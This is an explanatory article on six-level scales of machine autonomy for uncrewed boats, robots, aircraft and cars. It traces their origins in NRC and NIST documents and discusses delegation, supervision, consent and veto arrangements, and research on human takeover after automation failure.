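# Six-Level Scales of Machine Autonomy and the Design, Reliability and Testing Requirements They Set

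## What an autonomy level measures and where the six-level scale comes from

An autonomy level ranks a machine by how much of its assigned work it does without human input. Engineers and military planners use scales of these levels to describe uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles. Similar scales cover cars and, more recently, software agents, as in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. One of the older scales for uncrewed vehicles has six levels, from 0, where a person controls everything the machine does, to 5, where the machine needs no human input as long as it stays within the conditions its designers planned for.

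An autonomy level is a short name for how work is divided between a person and a machine. For example, a small uncrewed boat may map the seabed with sonar while an operator on shore steers it remotely with a joystick and a camera picture. The operator can instead load a list of waypoints and switch on the autopilot, which compares the boat's position and heading with the next waypoint and sets the thrust and rudder. With better software, the operator can outline an area on a chart, and the boat plans its own survey lines, runs them, and repeats any that produced poor sonar data. The division of work differs in these three cases, even though the hull, engine and sonar are the same.

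*Environment, Autonomy and Supervision*, a paper on standard terms for autonomous marine vessels, starts from the need to keep risk to the vessel, other vessels and human life within tolerable limits, whatever the vessel's size or job. Two organisations that operate such vessels can hardly compare those risks if one uses "autonomous" to mean a boat with an autopilot and the other uses it to mean a boat that plans for itself.

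### The six levels

The level names and numbers below come from the National Research Council's *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000). ONR is the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. The descriptions are shorter than the originals. The questions in the last column, added here, are an interpretation of those definitions.

| Level | Name | In one line | Question that separates it from the next lower level |
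|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-operated | Everything the machine does results directly from a person's control input. | (lowest level) |
| 1 | Human-assisted | The machine adds to a person's control input but does nothing without it. | Does the machine add any control action of its own? |
| 2 | Human-delegated | The machine runs a limited function by itself after a person switches it on, until a person switches it off. | Can the machine act with no human input alongside? |
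| 3 | Human-supervised | The machine carries out a range of tasks under a person's general direction while that person monitors it and can redirect it. | Does the person direct a range of tasks, rather than switch on one function? |
| 4 | Mixed-initiative | Both the person and the machine may start actions or take over control. | May the machine start something outside the tasks a person has given it? |
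| 5 | Fully autonomous | The machine does all its designed work without human intervention, within its design conditions. | Can the machine do all that work with no person taking part? |

The survey boat can operate at any of the six levels. Under plain joystick control it is at level 0, even if the operator's screen shows a depth reading, because the reading does not control the boat. It is at level 1 if the controller trims the rudder against a crosswind while the operator steers, but does nothing once the operator lets go of the stick. (Some writers use "human-assisted" in almost the opposite sense, for a machine that needs a person's help in the middle of a task.) With an autopilot that holds a course until someone switches it off, the boat is at level 2.

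At level 3, the operator assigns the boat an area, watches its progress and can call it back or send it elsewhere. At level 4, the boat may decide on its own to leave a survey line and look at an uncharted wreck, and the operator may also take the helm. At level 5, it would do everything it was designed to do without anyone ashore intervening.

The level numbers show only order. Level 4 is not twice level 2, and moving from level 0 to 1 may take only a cheap circuit board, while moving from 3 to 4 takes years of software work. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) describes a workshop at which some participants opposed numbering the levels because numbers suggest equal increases in capability. They preferred named modes, but others replied that soldiers relate to numbers better. Numbers can also make different scales look equivalent.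 The driving levels of the engineering body SAE International also run from 0 to 5, but they sort machines by other criteria.

### Automation, autonomy and permission to act

The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a definition under which automation covers any device or system that partly or wholly performs a function that a human operator used to perform or conceivably could. Both the boat's autopilot and an automatic bilge pump fit this definition. In research on human-robot interaction, autonomy predominantly means the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from an operator, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*.

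The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more demanding definition, which requires more than independence from people. Its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach goals assigned by people or another system.

A simple machine can run without human help and still not have a high level of autonomy. A washing machine runs for an hour with nobody near it, but Huang and colleagues recorded that participants in the 2003 workshop agreed washing machines should not rank high, because the difficulty of the task and the ability to adapt to surroundings also matter. Smart bombs also have no human interaction after release, but the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) classes them as "scripted"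 systems, which follow a preplanned script.

The six-level scale mostly ranks machines by how independently of people they operate. Level 3 also requires the machine to manage a wide variety of activities, but the scale does not separately measure the difficulty of the task or the surroundings. A boat that follows fixed waypoints across an empty lake may need less attention than a far more capable boat in a shipping lane. NIST's framework measures mission difficulty and environmental difficulty each on its own axis.

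A level can also describe what a machine is able to do or what someone permits it to do. The survey boat's software may be able to plan a whole survey (level 3), while the harbour master requires remote control (level 0) until the boat clears the breakwater. NIST defines a level of autonomy as an index of capability. But in an appendix on unresolved issues, its working group treated control as authority, and distinguished the operator's authority to command the machine from the machine's authority to act on its surroundings. The group added that levels of control do not necessarily correspond to levels of autonomy.

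In its 2000 review, the National Research Council gave considerable weight to what a machine should be permitted to do. It advised against pursuing level 5 for uncrewed combat aircraft "regardless of its technical or economic advantages", because commanders have to keep their forces coordinated, which would be true even if the software worked perfectly.

The middle levels depend on how large a piece of work the person hands over, so the scale needs names for pieces of work. NIST defines a task as a named activity that serves to achieve or maintain a goal, and a mission as the highest-level task that a machine receives. The NIST terminology has no entry for "task plan", but uses the phrase for the details of carrying out a task. The boat's mission might be to chart one side of a bay. Its tasks would include reaching the area, running the survey lines, keeping clear of traffic and returning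 home, and the task plan for the survey lines would set their order, the speed and the turns.

NIST distinguishes its terms by the level at which people intervene. In human-supervised work, people intervene mainly at the mission level; in human-delegated work, mainly at the task level; and in human-assisted work, mainly at the level of task plans, while the task is under way. An operator who corrects the boat's turn at the end of each line is therefore much more involved than one who chooses which side of the bay to chart, even if both look at the same screen.

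Operating conditions are the stated range of places, weather, traffic and tasks for which a machine is designed and approved. Every claim of full autonomy depends on them. The 2000 table limits level 5 to "all planned ranges of environmental conditions", and NIST limits its fully autonomous mode to a defined scope. A survey boat might be fully autonomous in light traffic, within ten nautical miles of shore and in moderate seas, but that rating gives its owner no information about how it would perform in a gale. The same problem came up for land vehicles at the 2003 workshop. For the single task of following a road, Huang and colleagues listed clear and missing markings, light and heavy traffic, straight and curved stretches, and snow and ice, and thought one vehicle might need several ratings to cover them all.

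A fallback is the person or machine that brings the system to safety when the machine fails or leaves its operating conditions. NIST does not use the word, but two of its entries describe the idea. Under "adapt to conditions", a machine that cannot continue its original mission reacts within the limits of its abilities. It may replan on board, stop or hover until an operator gives instructions, or carry on in a degraded state if the mission requires it. An emergency stop is an operator's command that cuts power to all moving functions, overrides every other control, and stays in effect until an operator resets the machine.

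An emergency stop is not safe everywhere. NIST notes that an uncrewed aircraft may be able to use one only on the ground, and its working group recorded a disagreement over whether the command should halt a machine at once or as safely as possible. Cutting a boat's engine stops the propeller, but wind and current keep moving the hull, perhaps towards rocks.

### From ten levels to six

The best-known early scale dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a decision can shift from person to computer. In the wording that later writers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the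 person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

This scale suits single choices by the survey boat, such as whether to turn away from a fishing vessel. The six-level scale describes the working arrangement for the whole boat and doesn't make the same fine distinctions about who is told what after a decision. The National Research Council committee of 2000 knew the earlier work, and referred readers to later reports by Sheridan and papers by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman for other classifications.

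The committee's own table came out of a dispute over how ambitious ONR's plans should be. ONR's planners had imagined cooperating uncrewed aircraft fighting the naval air war of 2020. People would assign missions, and software would handle takeoff, targets, unexpected events and the decision to return. ONR asked for an outside review, and a committee of sixteen met in December 1999 and January 2000, according to the National Research Council.

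In its summary, the National Research Council committee approved of ONR's direction but faulted it for leaving out the intermediate levels through which people and machines would inevitably pass as the technology proved itself. The table named those levels, and the committee used it to place most automation in combat aviation at level 2. It judged that level 2 was very unlikely to be enough for uncrewed combat aircraft, which would need level 3 or 4 because communicating with them in combat is difficult. The committee expected navies to reach those levels gradually, with Marines at first demanding direct human control of any aircraft that gave them close air support.

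Other parts of the US military were drawing up their own scales in these years, and the National Research Council's 2005 study describes three. The team behind the X-45, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, used four levels: manual operation, management by consent, management by exception, and fully autonomous. The Army had ten levels for its Future Combat Systems programme, a large plan for new vehicles, including many robots. The Air Force had "autonomous control levels", which separately rate how a machine observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

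Levels on one of these scales cannot be converted into levels on another. At the X-45 team's lowest level, a person controls every mission function but the aircraft flies itself, and automatic flight control would be level 2 in the 2000 table. The 2005 study found that the intermediate levels of one scale often seemed unrelated to those of another, and that no single scale was accepted across the range of users.

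An ad hoc working group on autonomy levels for unmanned systems first met at NIST on 18 July 2003, with participants from the Defense Department, the Army, the Air Force and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Transportation. According to Huang and colleagues, the participants wanted more autonomy because radio links could not carry enough data for remote driving, operators close to a vehicle were in danger, and one vehicle could require several trained people. The reasons for wanting *levels* had more to do with procurement. The Army needed definitions by October 2003 to write requirements for Future Combat Systems, and government evaluators wanted a way to check the autonomy that contractors offered.

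Participants at that first meeting found it harder to agree on what to measure. Their definitions of autonomy ranged from "having free will" to a system's own ability to achieve its goals. They favoured a simple scale for soldiers and commanders, starting at 0 or 1 and ending at 10, and assigned a team of six to define terms, find ways to measure autonomy and draft a model. The group held a second workshop that September, issued its first terminology in January 2004 and published a revised version in October 2008.

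The 2008 NIST document contains most of the six names but not the six-level scale. It lists human-operated, human-assisted, human-delegated and human-supervised as types of human-robot interaction. It lists "fully autonomous" separately as one of four modes of operation, along with semi-autonomous, teleoperation and remote control. It has no entry for mixed-initiative. Readers have since treated the modes as levels. For example, the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes the NIST framework as defining four levels, starting with remote control.

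### Who wrote the table

The 2000 review is the earliest known document that sets out all six names together.

The National Research Council committee probably drafted the table of levels itself, though the table could also have come from an uncredited briefing slide. The committee gave no source for it, but did footnote ONR's briefing when it quoted ONR's vision, and Sheridan and Parasuraman for the alternatives. It also remarked that ONR's team "spoke of intelligent autonomy but did not explicitly define it", and then offered the table as "one possible classification", a coarse mapping of something that arguably has many dimensions. ONR is still a plausible source, since it commissioned and paid for the review, one of its staff served as liaison to the committee, and its contractors briefed the members on autonomy at some length.

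If a member did write it, the name is not on record because the review was published as the committee's consensus. Norman Geddes is one possibility. He worked on decision aids for automated vehicles and had published the paper *Associate Systems* (1997), which proposed a framework for human-machine cooperation. This makes him worth investigating but falls well short of proof, and other members also had backgrounds in artificial intelligence.

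The link between the 2000 table and NIST's terms is just as uncertain. "Human-delegated" is an unusual phrase, so two groups probably did not coin it independently within a few years. But NIST's reference list omits the 2000 review, and its four "human-" entries cite no source, although the editors cited sources for other definitions. Direct borrowing and a shared source that neither group named would explain the overlap equally well.

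The table is not binding. According to the front matter of the review, as printed by the National Research Council, the content does not necessarily reflect the position or policy of the Navy or the government, and readers should infer no official endorsement. A buyer who asks for a "level 3" survey boat based on the table is relying on a committee's suggestion, and would be wise to write the definition into the contract.

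## Human-operated and human-assisted systems

Everything a human-operated machine (level 0) does results directly from a person's control input, but it may still carry sensors and report what they measure. Under the four-level table in the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a human-operated machine may give "information-only responses to sensed data", provided a person makes all the decisions.

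Suppose an engineer uses a joystick to drive a robot through a drainage tunnel to look for cracks. If a high reading from the robot's gas sensor only sets off an alarm, the robot is still at level 0. If the reading also cuts the motors, the robot is no longer at level 0, because the sensor reading, rather than the engineer, stops it.

Monitoring at level 0 can be elaborate. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues described robot control software they were developing at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In its teleoperated setting, the software gives the person the next step and uses the robot's sensors to check whether that step has happened. In their example, the person is supposed to grasp a light with the left arm but closes the right gripper by mistake and picks up a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting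 for the left arm to grasp something and does not intervene. The robot is at level 0 throughout the mistake, even though the same software could have carried out the whole task in its autonomous setting.

Some scales rank a machine higher if it reports its own status. In the Army's ten-level scale, as the National Research Council reprinted it in 2005, a vehicle that only takes steering commands is at level 1, and one that also reports its health and position is at level 2. These reports help a distant driver, who cannot feel the vehicle start to tip. But the driver still gives every steering command, so both vehicles would be at level 0 on the six-level scale.

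The word "everything" in the definition cannot be quite literal. In a footnote, the National Research Council called total human control "somewhat unrealistic", because all hardware has some low-level parts that work automatically. The tunnel robot's motor controller, for example, may raise the current on a slope to hold the speed the operator sets with the joystick. Few engineers would call that autonomy, but the definition doesn't specify when such parts count as assistance.

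### Remote control and teleoperation

NIST defines human-operated work as remote control or teleoperation. In remote control, the operator is off the machine, watches it directly and controls it continuously. In teleoperation, the operator relies on sensory feedback, such as video. An engineer driving a robot with a joystick is using remote control while the robot is in plain view and teleoperation once it has gone round a bend, even though the joystick and motors work as before.

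NIST's definition of teleoperation is slightly broader than the strict wording of level 0 because it lets the robot steer itself between commands. It includes an operator who "assigns incremental goals on a continuous basis", for instance by clicking on a spot a metre ahead, waiting for the robot to roll there, and clicking again. Kortenkamp and colleagues used a narrower definition, in which the person's commands go straight to the robot's motors and bypass the control software completely.

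Delay limits both kinds of control, but it limits teleoperation more. A remote-control operator sees the machine as it is now, and only the command takes time to arrive. A teleoperator also sees an old picture. If *T* is the total time from the moment the camera records an obstacle to the moment the brakes act, a robot moving at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a*

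to stop. Suppose the tunnel robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the engineer takes half a second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second. The robot then covers 2 metres before it starts to brake and 1 metre while braking, or 3 metres in all. One more second of delay raises the total to 5 metres. If the camera shows obstacles clearly only 3 metres ahead, the engineer would then have to slow down to about 1.3 metres per second.

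Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who sees the robot drifting left steers right, sees no change because the picture is old, and steers further right. By the time the picture shows the turn, the robot has turned too far. The operator can avoid this by making a small movement and waiting for the result, but this is slow. Some tasks need corrections faster than a distant person can see, decide and send a command, so the machine has to make them itself. This problem was part of what led Sheridan and Verplank to their ten levels. Better radios can reduce the delay only so far, because a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back even at the speed of light.

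Losing the link altogether is worse, because a purely human-operated machine has no fallback except its operator, who can no longer help. A remote-control operator can still watch what happens next, but a teleoperator loses the picture as well as the controls. DoD lists caves, deep water and areas with enemy jamming among the places where outside control is very limited or impossible. A cable avoids jamming but, as NIST points out in its entry on tethers, limits the machine's range to the length of the cable.

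Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine will do when commands stop arriving. If the tunnel robot's motors run only while it receives a signal, it stops and remains at level 0, because it still does nothing without a person's input. If it turns round and drives back to the entrance, it is acting without that input and is above level 0, at least for the return trip. Adding this behaviour can make the robot safer to own but harder to classify at a single level.

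### Human assistance

Power steering and anti-lock brakes are examples of human assistance (level 1), in which the machine adds to a person's control input but does nothing without it.

In a car with electric power steering, a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and a motor adds force in the same direction, with more help at parking speed than on a motorway. In the simplest design, the motor's torque is the driver's torque multiplied by a number that depends on the car's speed, so the motor adds none when the driver applies none. Power steering is close to the bottom of level 1, since the tunnel robot's motor controller also supplies extra effort to carry out a command. It matters little whether either system is classed as level 1 or the level below, because neither can start a movement.

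Anti-lock brakes are a clearer example of a human-assisted system. When the driver presses the pedal, a computer compares the speed of each wheel with an estimate of the car's speed. If a wheel is about to lock, the computer releases some of its brake pressure, lets the wheel turn, and restores the pressure. It does this several times a second, which the driver could not do by foot. When the pedal is up, there is no pressure to release, so the system does nothing. The computer often applies less braking pressure than the driver's push on the pedal would otherwise produce, so "adding" to a person's input must include reducing it.

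DoD's table has no assisted level, and anti-lock brakes fit badly into it. They do more than provide information, so they don't belong under "human operated". The next level up covers functions that a person switches on and leaves running, but DoD's wording requires these to act "in mutual exclusion of human operation", and anti-lock brakes work only while the driver is braking. The six-level scale's assisted level covers machines that act at the same time as a person.

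### Two meanings of "assisted"

On the six-level scale, a "human-assisted" machine is one that assists a person, but NIST uses the term for a machine that a person assists. NIST's usage fits the grammar better, because "human-operated" and "human-supervised" machines are ones that a human operates or supervises.

In practice, it is common both for people to help machines and for machines to help people. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted their robot to recognise abnormal situations, stop and ask for human assistance, even at steps where the plan did not call for it. NIST likewise describes a supervisor who can assign an operator "to assist a robot". On the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) scale, the level above "manual" is "machine-assisted", meaning that the machine helps the person.

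The two readings can give the same robot different ranks. Suppose the tunnel robot has two modes. In joystick mode, the engineer drives, and software adjusts each track's speed to stop it slipping on wet concrete. In patrol mode, the engineer switches the robot on and it follows the tunnel by itself, but it stops at anything it cannot get past and waits for the engineer to steer it round.

| Mode | Six-level scale | NIST's terms |
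|---|---|---|
| Joystick, with slip control | Human-assisted (level 1) | Human-operated |
| Patrol, with help at obstacles | Human-delegated (level 2) | Human-assisted |

Both schemes rank patrol mode above joystick mode, but they use the name "human-assisted" for different modes. A water company that asks for a "human-assisted inspection robot" expecting patrol mode could therefore receive a joystick robot with good traction, and the supplier could cite a published table to justify it.

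The car industry's term "driver assistance" can also mislead. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, uses it for level 1 cars, in which the system gives continuous help with either speed or steering while the driver remains fully responsible. The machine assists the person here too, but cruise control, a typical feature at NHTSA's level 1, holds the car's speed with the driver's feet off the pedals, so it fails the requirement that the machine do nothing without human input. It belongs at level 2 on the six-level scale because a person switches it on and leaves it running.

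A buyer can avoid these problems by describing the behaviour as well as naming the level. For joystick mode, the specification could state that the robot moves only while the operator holds the joystick, and that software may adjust track speeds during that time. For patrol mode, it could state that the robot drives the tunnel without operator input, and stops and asks for help when it cannot pass an obstacle. A tester can quickly tell the two modes apart by letting go of the joystick. If the robot may ask for help, the specification must also define what triggers a request, how long the robot can safely wait, and what it does if nobody answers. If the robot helps the operator, the specification should state whether the robot may reduce or refuse a command. These recommendations are based on engineering reasoning, and neither the 2000 table nor NIST's terminology requires them.

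### Three boundary cases

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls back far enough to stall the wing, some of these computers raise the nose only as far as is safe. The level 0 definition doesn't clearly settle whether such an aircraft is human-operated, because the computer limits the pilot's command but everything the aircraft does still results from the pilot's input. DoD's wording is more useful because it requires a person to make all the decisions. The pilot no longer does, so the aircraft is not human-operated.

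Flight envelope protection fits level 1 if "adds to a person's control input" includes limiting that input, as it must for anti-lock brakes. The comparison is imperfect because a driver who brakes hard almost always wants what anti-lock brakes provide, while a pilot may have a reason to pull harder than the computer allows. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits. Airbus's normal flight controls enforce firm limits, whereas a Boeing 777 pilot can override the protection by using more force. Both arrangements could be called level 1, so a buyer cannot tell from the level whether the pilot can override the computer.

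The clause "does nothing without it" can also distinguish between functions within one aircraft. A function that limits the pilot's pull on the stick acts only when the pilot pulls. But many fly-by-wire aircraft also correct for gusts after the pilot has let go of the stick, and that function is not human assistance under the strict definition.

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera or radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. It is not at level 1, because a level 1 function "does nothing without" the driver's input, and here the driver has given no braking input. Steering or pressing the accelerator does not count. If input to any control were enough, cruise control would be human assistance whenever the driver had a hand on the wheel, and the clause would exclude almost nothing.

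Emergency braking is harder to place. Level 2 is the closest fit if starting the car counts as switching the function on, but emergency braking interrupts a person's driving rather than taking over a task the person has handed to it. In SAE International's guide to its driving levels, the test is *sustained* control of steering or speed. Emergency braking lasts only a second or two, so SAE's standard lists it at level 0, along with warnings.

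Official guides to the driving levels disagree about emergency braking. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* lists it among the features of level 2 vehicles, though it may only be describing the equipment that such cars usually have. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE shares with the international standards body ISO, applies a level to the features engaged at the time and not to the vehicle. A buyer would do better to state the level of the ordinary driving and list emergency braking separately, with the conditions that trigger it.

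A remotely driven robot that stops before obstacles by itself is at level 1. For example, a tunnel robot may halt half a metre from a fallen brick while the engineer is still pushing the joystick forward. A level 0 robot would have kept going. The robot is no higher than level 1 because it moves only while the engineer is driving it, and the stopping function is not needed once the joystick is released. Kortenkamp and colleagues also distinguished such robots from teleoperated ones, using the term "guided" control for a robot that a person always guides but that can avoid obstacles or grasp objects by itself.

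The robot's stop looks much like emergency braking, but the two are classified differently because the machines move differently. A car keeps rolling after the driver lifts both feet, so its computer may have to brake without any pedal input, whereas the tunnel robot stops when the engineer lets go of the joystick. If the robot could also back away from an approaching person while the joystick was centred, it would be acting without input and would no longer fit level 1.

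The same obstacle software can run at different levels of autonomy. Kortenkamp and colleagues gave the example of a program that moves a robot arm around obstacles in the same way whether a person or another program tells it where to go. Similarly, if the engineer switches on a route planner to replace the joystick commands, the tunnel robot moves from level 1 to level 2 with its obstacle software unchanged.

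## Human-delegated and human-supervised systems

In human delegation (level 2), a person hands a limited function to the machine and takes it back by switching the function off. For example, the operator of the survey boat may set a heading of 090 degrees and engage the autopilot, which then controls the rudder.

The operator remains responsible for everything outside the delegated function. An autopilot set only to hold a heading of 090 degrees will steer a boat onto a sandbank if one lies in its path, so the operator still has to notice when that heading is no longer sensible.

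During delegation, the person and the machine do not control the function at the same time, which DoD's table calls "mutual exclusion". The rule applies only to the delegated function, not the whole boat, so the operator can change speed or start the sonar while the autopilot steers. Designers have to decide what happens if the operator turns the wheel anyway. The autopilot can disengage, or it can ignore the wheel until the operator switches the autopilot off. If it adds the operator's movement to its own, both are steering and the system no longer fits level 2.

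The person also has to know whether they or the machine is in control. In March 1994, the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy held the control wheel against the autopilot long enough that the autopilot disengaged from the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, but kept controlling the rest. A light came on but no alarm sounded. The crew realised too late what had happened, and all 75 people on board died.

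Under human supervision (level 3), the person gives general direction for a range of tasks, monitors the machine and can redirect it. The survey boat may repeat a line or give way to a ferry on its own, but it may start only actions that are part of its assigned tasks.

The 2000 table also requires a supervised machine to give enough insight into its workings for the supervisor to understand it and redirect it properly. A boat that plans well but shows only its position on a map doesn't meet this requirement, because a supervisor who sees it turn north cannot tell whether it is repeating a line, avoiding a ferry or following a faulty compass.

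### Input at the level of the task or the mission

Under NIST's test, a system is human-delegated if human input is mainly at the task level and human-supervised if the input is mainly at the mission level. For example, an operator is delegating when they tell a survey boat to run line 14, wait for it to finish and then tell it to run line 15. An operator who tells the boat to chart the east side of the bay by Friday is supervising.

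The word "mainly" allows for exceptions, so a supervisor who steps in once a day to correct a single task is still a supervisor. An evaluator could apply the test by recording all commands for a week and sorting them into tasks and missions. If 40 of 50 commands concerned single tasks, the people on shore were delegating, even if the manufacturer sold the boat as a supervised system.

One weakness of this test is that NIST defines a mission as the highest-level task a machine receives, so what counts as a mission depends on the machine. If a simple boat receives only headings, holding a heading is its mission, and its operator gives all input at the mission level. The six-level scale avoids this by requiring a level 3 machine to manage a range of tasks. A sensible specification would require both that the person sets the mission and that the machine breaks it into different tasks and arranges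 them itself.

NIST also separates the supervisor from the operator. The supervisor follows the progress of one or more robots and gives directions for the mission. If a robot has trouble with its surroundings, the operator diagnoses the problem, solves it if possible and returns control to the supervisor. If the operator cannot solve it, a mechanic may have to take over. One person can fill several of these roles, but each role needs different skills and equipment. A company that provides only a supervisor's desk, with a map and a recall button, may have nobody who can steer its boat out of trouble.

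### An autopilot with a long list of waypoints

A boat that follows 400 preloaded waypoints on autopilot for nine hours, without further input from the operator, is at level 2 on the six-level scale. The autopilot repeats one function, steering to the next waypoint, and the operator did the planning before the boat left. This can look like supervised work because the boat covers a whole survey area while someone on shore watches.

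NIST defines a waypoint as an intermediate location that a machine must pass through, within a given tolerance, on its way to a goal. This definition supports this answer, because a person who supplies 400 waypoints has specified in great detail how to carry out the work rather than given general direction.

Other classifications treat this boat differently. If it runs with its radio off, the National Research Council would class it as "scripted", like a smart bomb. The council's 2005 study calls a system "supervised" if operators use a communications link to make decisions, interpret sensor data or diagnose problems. The boat could therefore count as supervised if someone on shore interprets the sonar pictures as they arrive. On the Army's ten-level scale, a vehicle follows a path planned by someone else at level 3 and starts to make its own local plans at level 4.

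A longer or more varied list of instructions does not raise the boat's autonomy level. If the operator added instructions to lower a probe at waypoint 12 and take a water sample at waypoint 30, the boat would still be following a script. Closer supervision does not raise the level either, because it does not change what the autopilot can do.

A better test is to put an obstacle in the boat's path. If a barge has anchored on waypoint 57, a plain autopilot steers into it. A better one steers round the barge and rejoins the list, which makes the delegated function larger but leaves the boat at level 2. A level 3 boat plans how to fill the gap in its chart. It may survey the rest of the area first and come back after the barge has left, or run extra lines on either side of it. Without an obstacle, the boat's track could be identical at both levels, because a level 3 boat may well generate its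 own list of 400 waypoints and pass it to the same autopilot. The tester therefore has to look at how the boat responds to an obstacle.

### Management by consent and by exception

A supervisor can direct a machine in general terms and still keep control of particular decisions. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the supervisor stops it. These two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Both appear in the X-45 experimental combat aircraft's four-level scale, which the National Research Council reprinted in 2005.

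| X-45 level | What the system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Flies the aircraft | Directs and controls all mission functions |
| 2. Management by consent | Recommends actions for selected functions and asks for information or decisions at key points | Answers the requests |
| 3. Management by exception | Carries out mission functions when there is too little time for the operator to intervene; reports progress and raises exceptions | May override, change, cancel or redirect actions within set time limits, and decides the exceptions |
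| 4. Fully autonomous | Carries out mission functions when there is too little time for the operator to intervene; reports progress | Receives the reports |

The descriptions of the system's work at levels 3 and 4 are almost the same, except that level 4 leaves out the operator's power to override and the exceptions that the operator decides. If its commanders took the override away, an X-45 could therefore move from level 3 to level 4 without any improvement in its software.

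The two arrangements differ most when the operator does not answer. If the radio link fails or the operator is busy, a machine under consent does nothing, while a machine under exception goes ahead. Suppose the survey boat proposes 100 course changes in a day, of which 95 are sensible and 5 are dangerous, and the operator reviews 80% of them in time and always judges correctly. Under consent, the boat makes 76 of the sensible changes and none of the dangerous ones, but loses the other 19 sensible changes. Under exception, it makes all 95 sensible changes and, on average, one dangerous one.

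With these invented figures, consent is the better choice if one dangerous change does more harm than missing 19 sensible ones. That is likely for releasing a weapon and unlikely for adjusting a survey line. The comparison leaves out some effects on the supervisor, who may be prompted to look by a waiting machine, or may stop reading proposals carefully after approving 95 sensible ones.

Management by exception also needs a time limit that a person can meet. The X-45 scale lets the operator cancel actions only "within defined time lines". If the software allows four seconds for a veto and the operator needs ten seconds to understand the proposal, the time limit will pass before the operator can decide whether to veto it.

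Requiring an operator's consent and allowing an operator's veto are not levels on the six-level scale. A level 3 boat could choose its own survey lines, ask for consent before entering a shipping lane, and allow a veto before it returns to port. The contract should state which decisions need consent, which allow a veto, how long the machine waits, and what it does if nobody replies. The names of levels are also a poor guide to these arrangements. On a European six-level scale for crewless ships, "delegated" is level 3, but management by consent fits level 2, "directed", where the vessel may suggest actions but needs the operator's permission to carry them out.

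### How much time a supervisor has

A supervisor who can redirect a machine can help only if they notice trouble early enough. Suppose the survey boat is moving at 3 metres per second towards a rock 300 metres away that its sensors have missed. It will reach the rock in 100 seconds. It takes 40 seconds to understand the picture, choose a response, send the command and turn the boat, so the supervisor must look at the screen within the first 60 seconds.

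If the supervisor looks every *I* seconds, the time available is *A* and the response takes *R*, the chance of looking soon enough is

*p* = (*A* − *R*)/*I*

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1, and trouble is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks. For a supervisor who looks every two minutes, the chance is 60/120, or 50%. Looking every minute would raise it to 100%. If the boat travels twice as fast, only 50 seconds are available, and the chance for a supervisor who looks every two minutes falls to about 8%.

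This calculation favors the supervisor because it assumes that one look always reveals the problem. An alarm would remove the wait for the next look, but the boat can sound one only if it detects a problem, and in this example its sensors have missed the rock.

The calculation also treats *R* as fixed. A person who has been watching a map may first have to work out where the boat is and what the current is doing, which someone who has been steering for an hour already knows. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Most of the research on supervision is about whether automation makes this awareness worse, and whether people then take over more slowly or less well.

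### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Endsley and Esin Kiris published an influential experiment on this question in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices in a specialised field. They compared five arrangements: manual work, advice, consent, veto and full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller under intermediate arrangements, in which people still took part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

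The result of a single experiment could reflect its particular task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the "lumberjack effect" in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The effect is the prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation depends on how much of a job the machine does and how far it goes from gathering information towards acting on it.

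The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means that the rankings match exactly, −1 means that they run in opposite directions, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
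| Performance after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results support the lumberjack effect, but the benefit during normal work was more consistent than the harm after a failure. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the strongest cases, with a tau of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure. Tau measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so a value of −0.34 doesn't show how many seconds a supervisor loses or how many failures go unnoticed.

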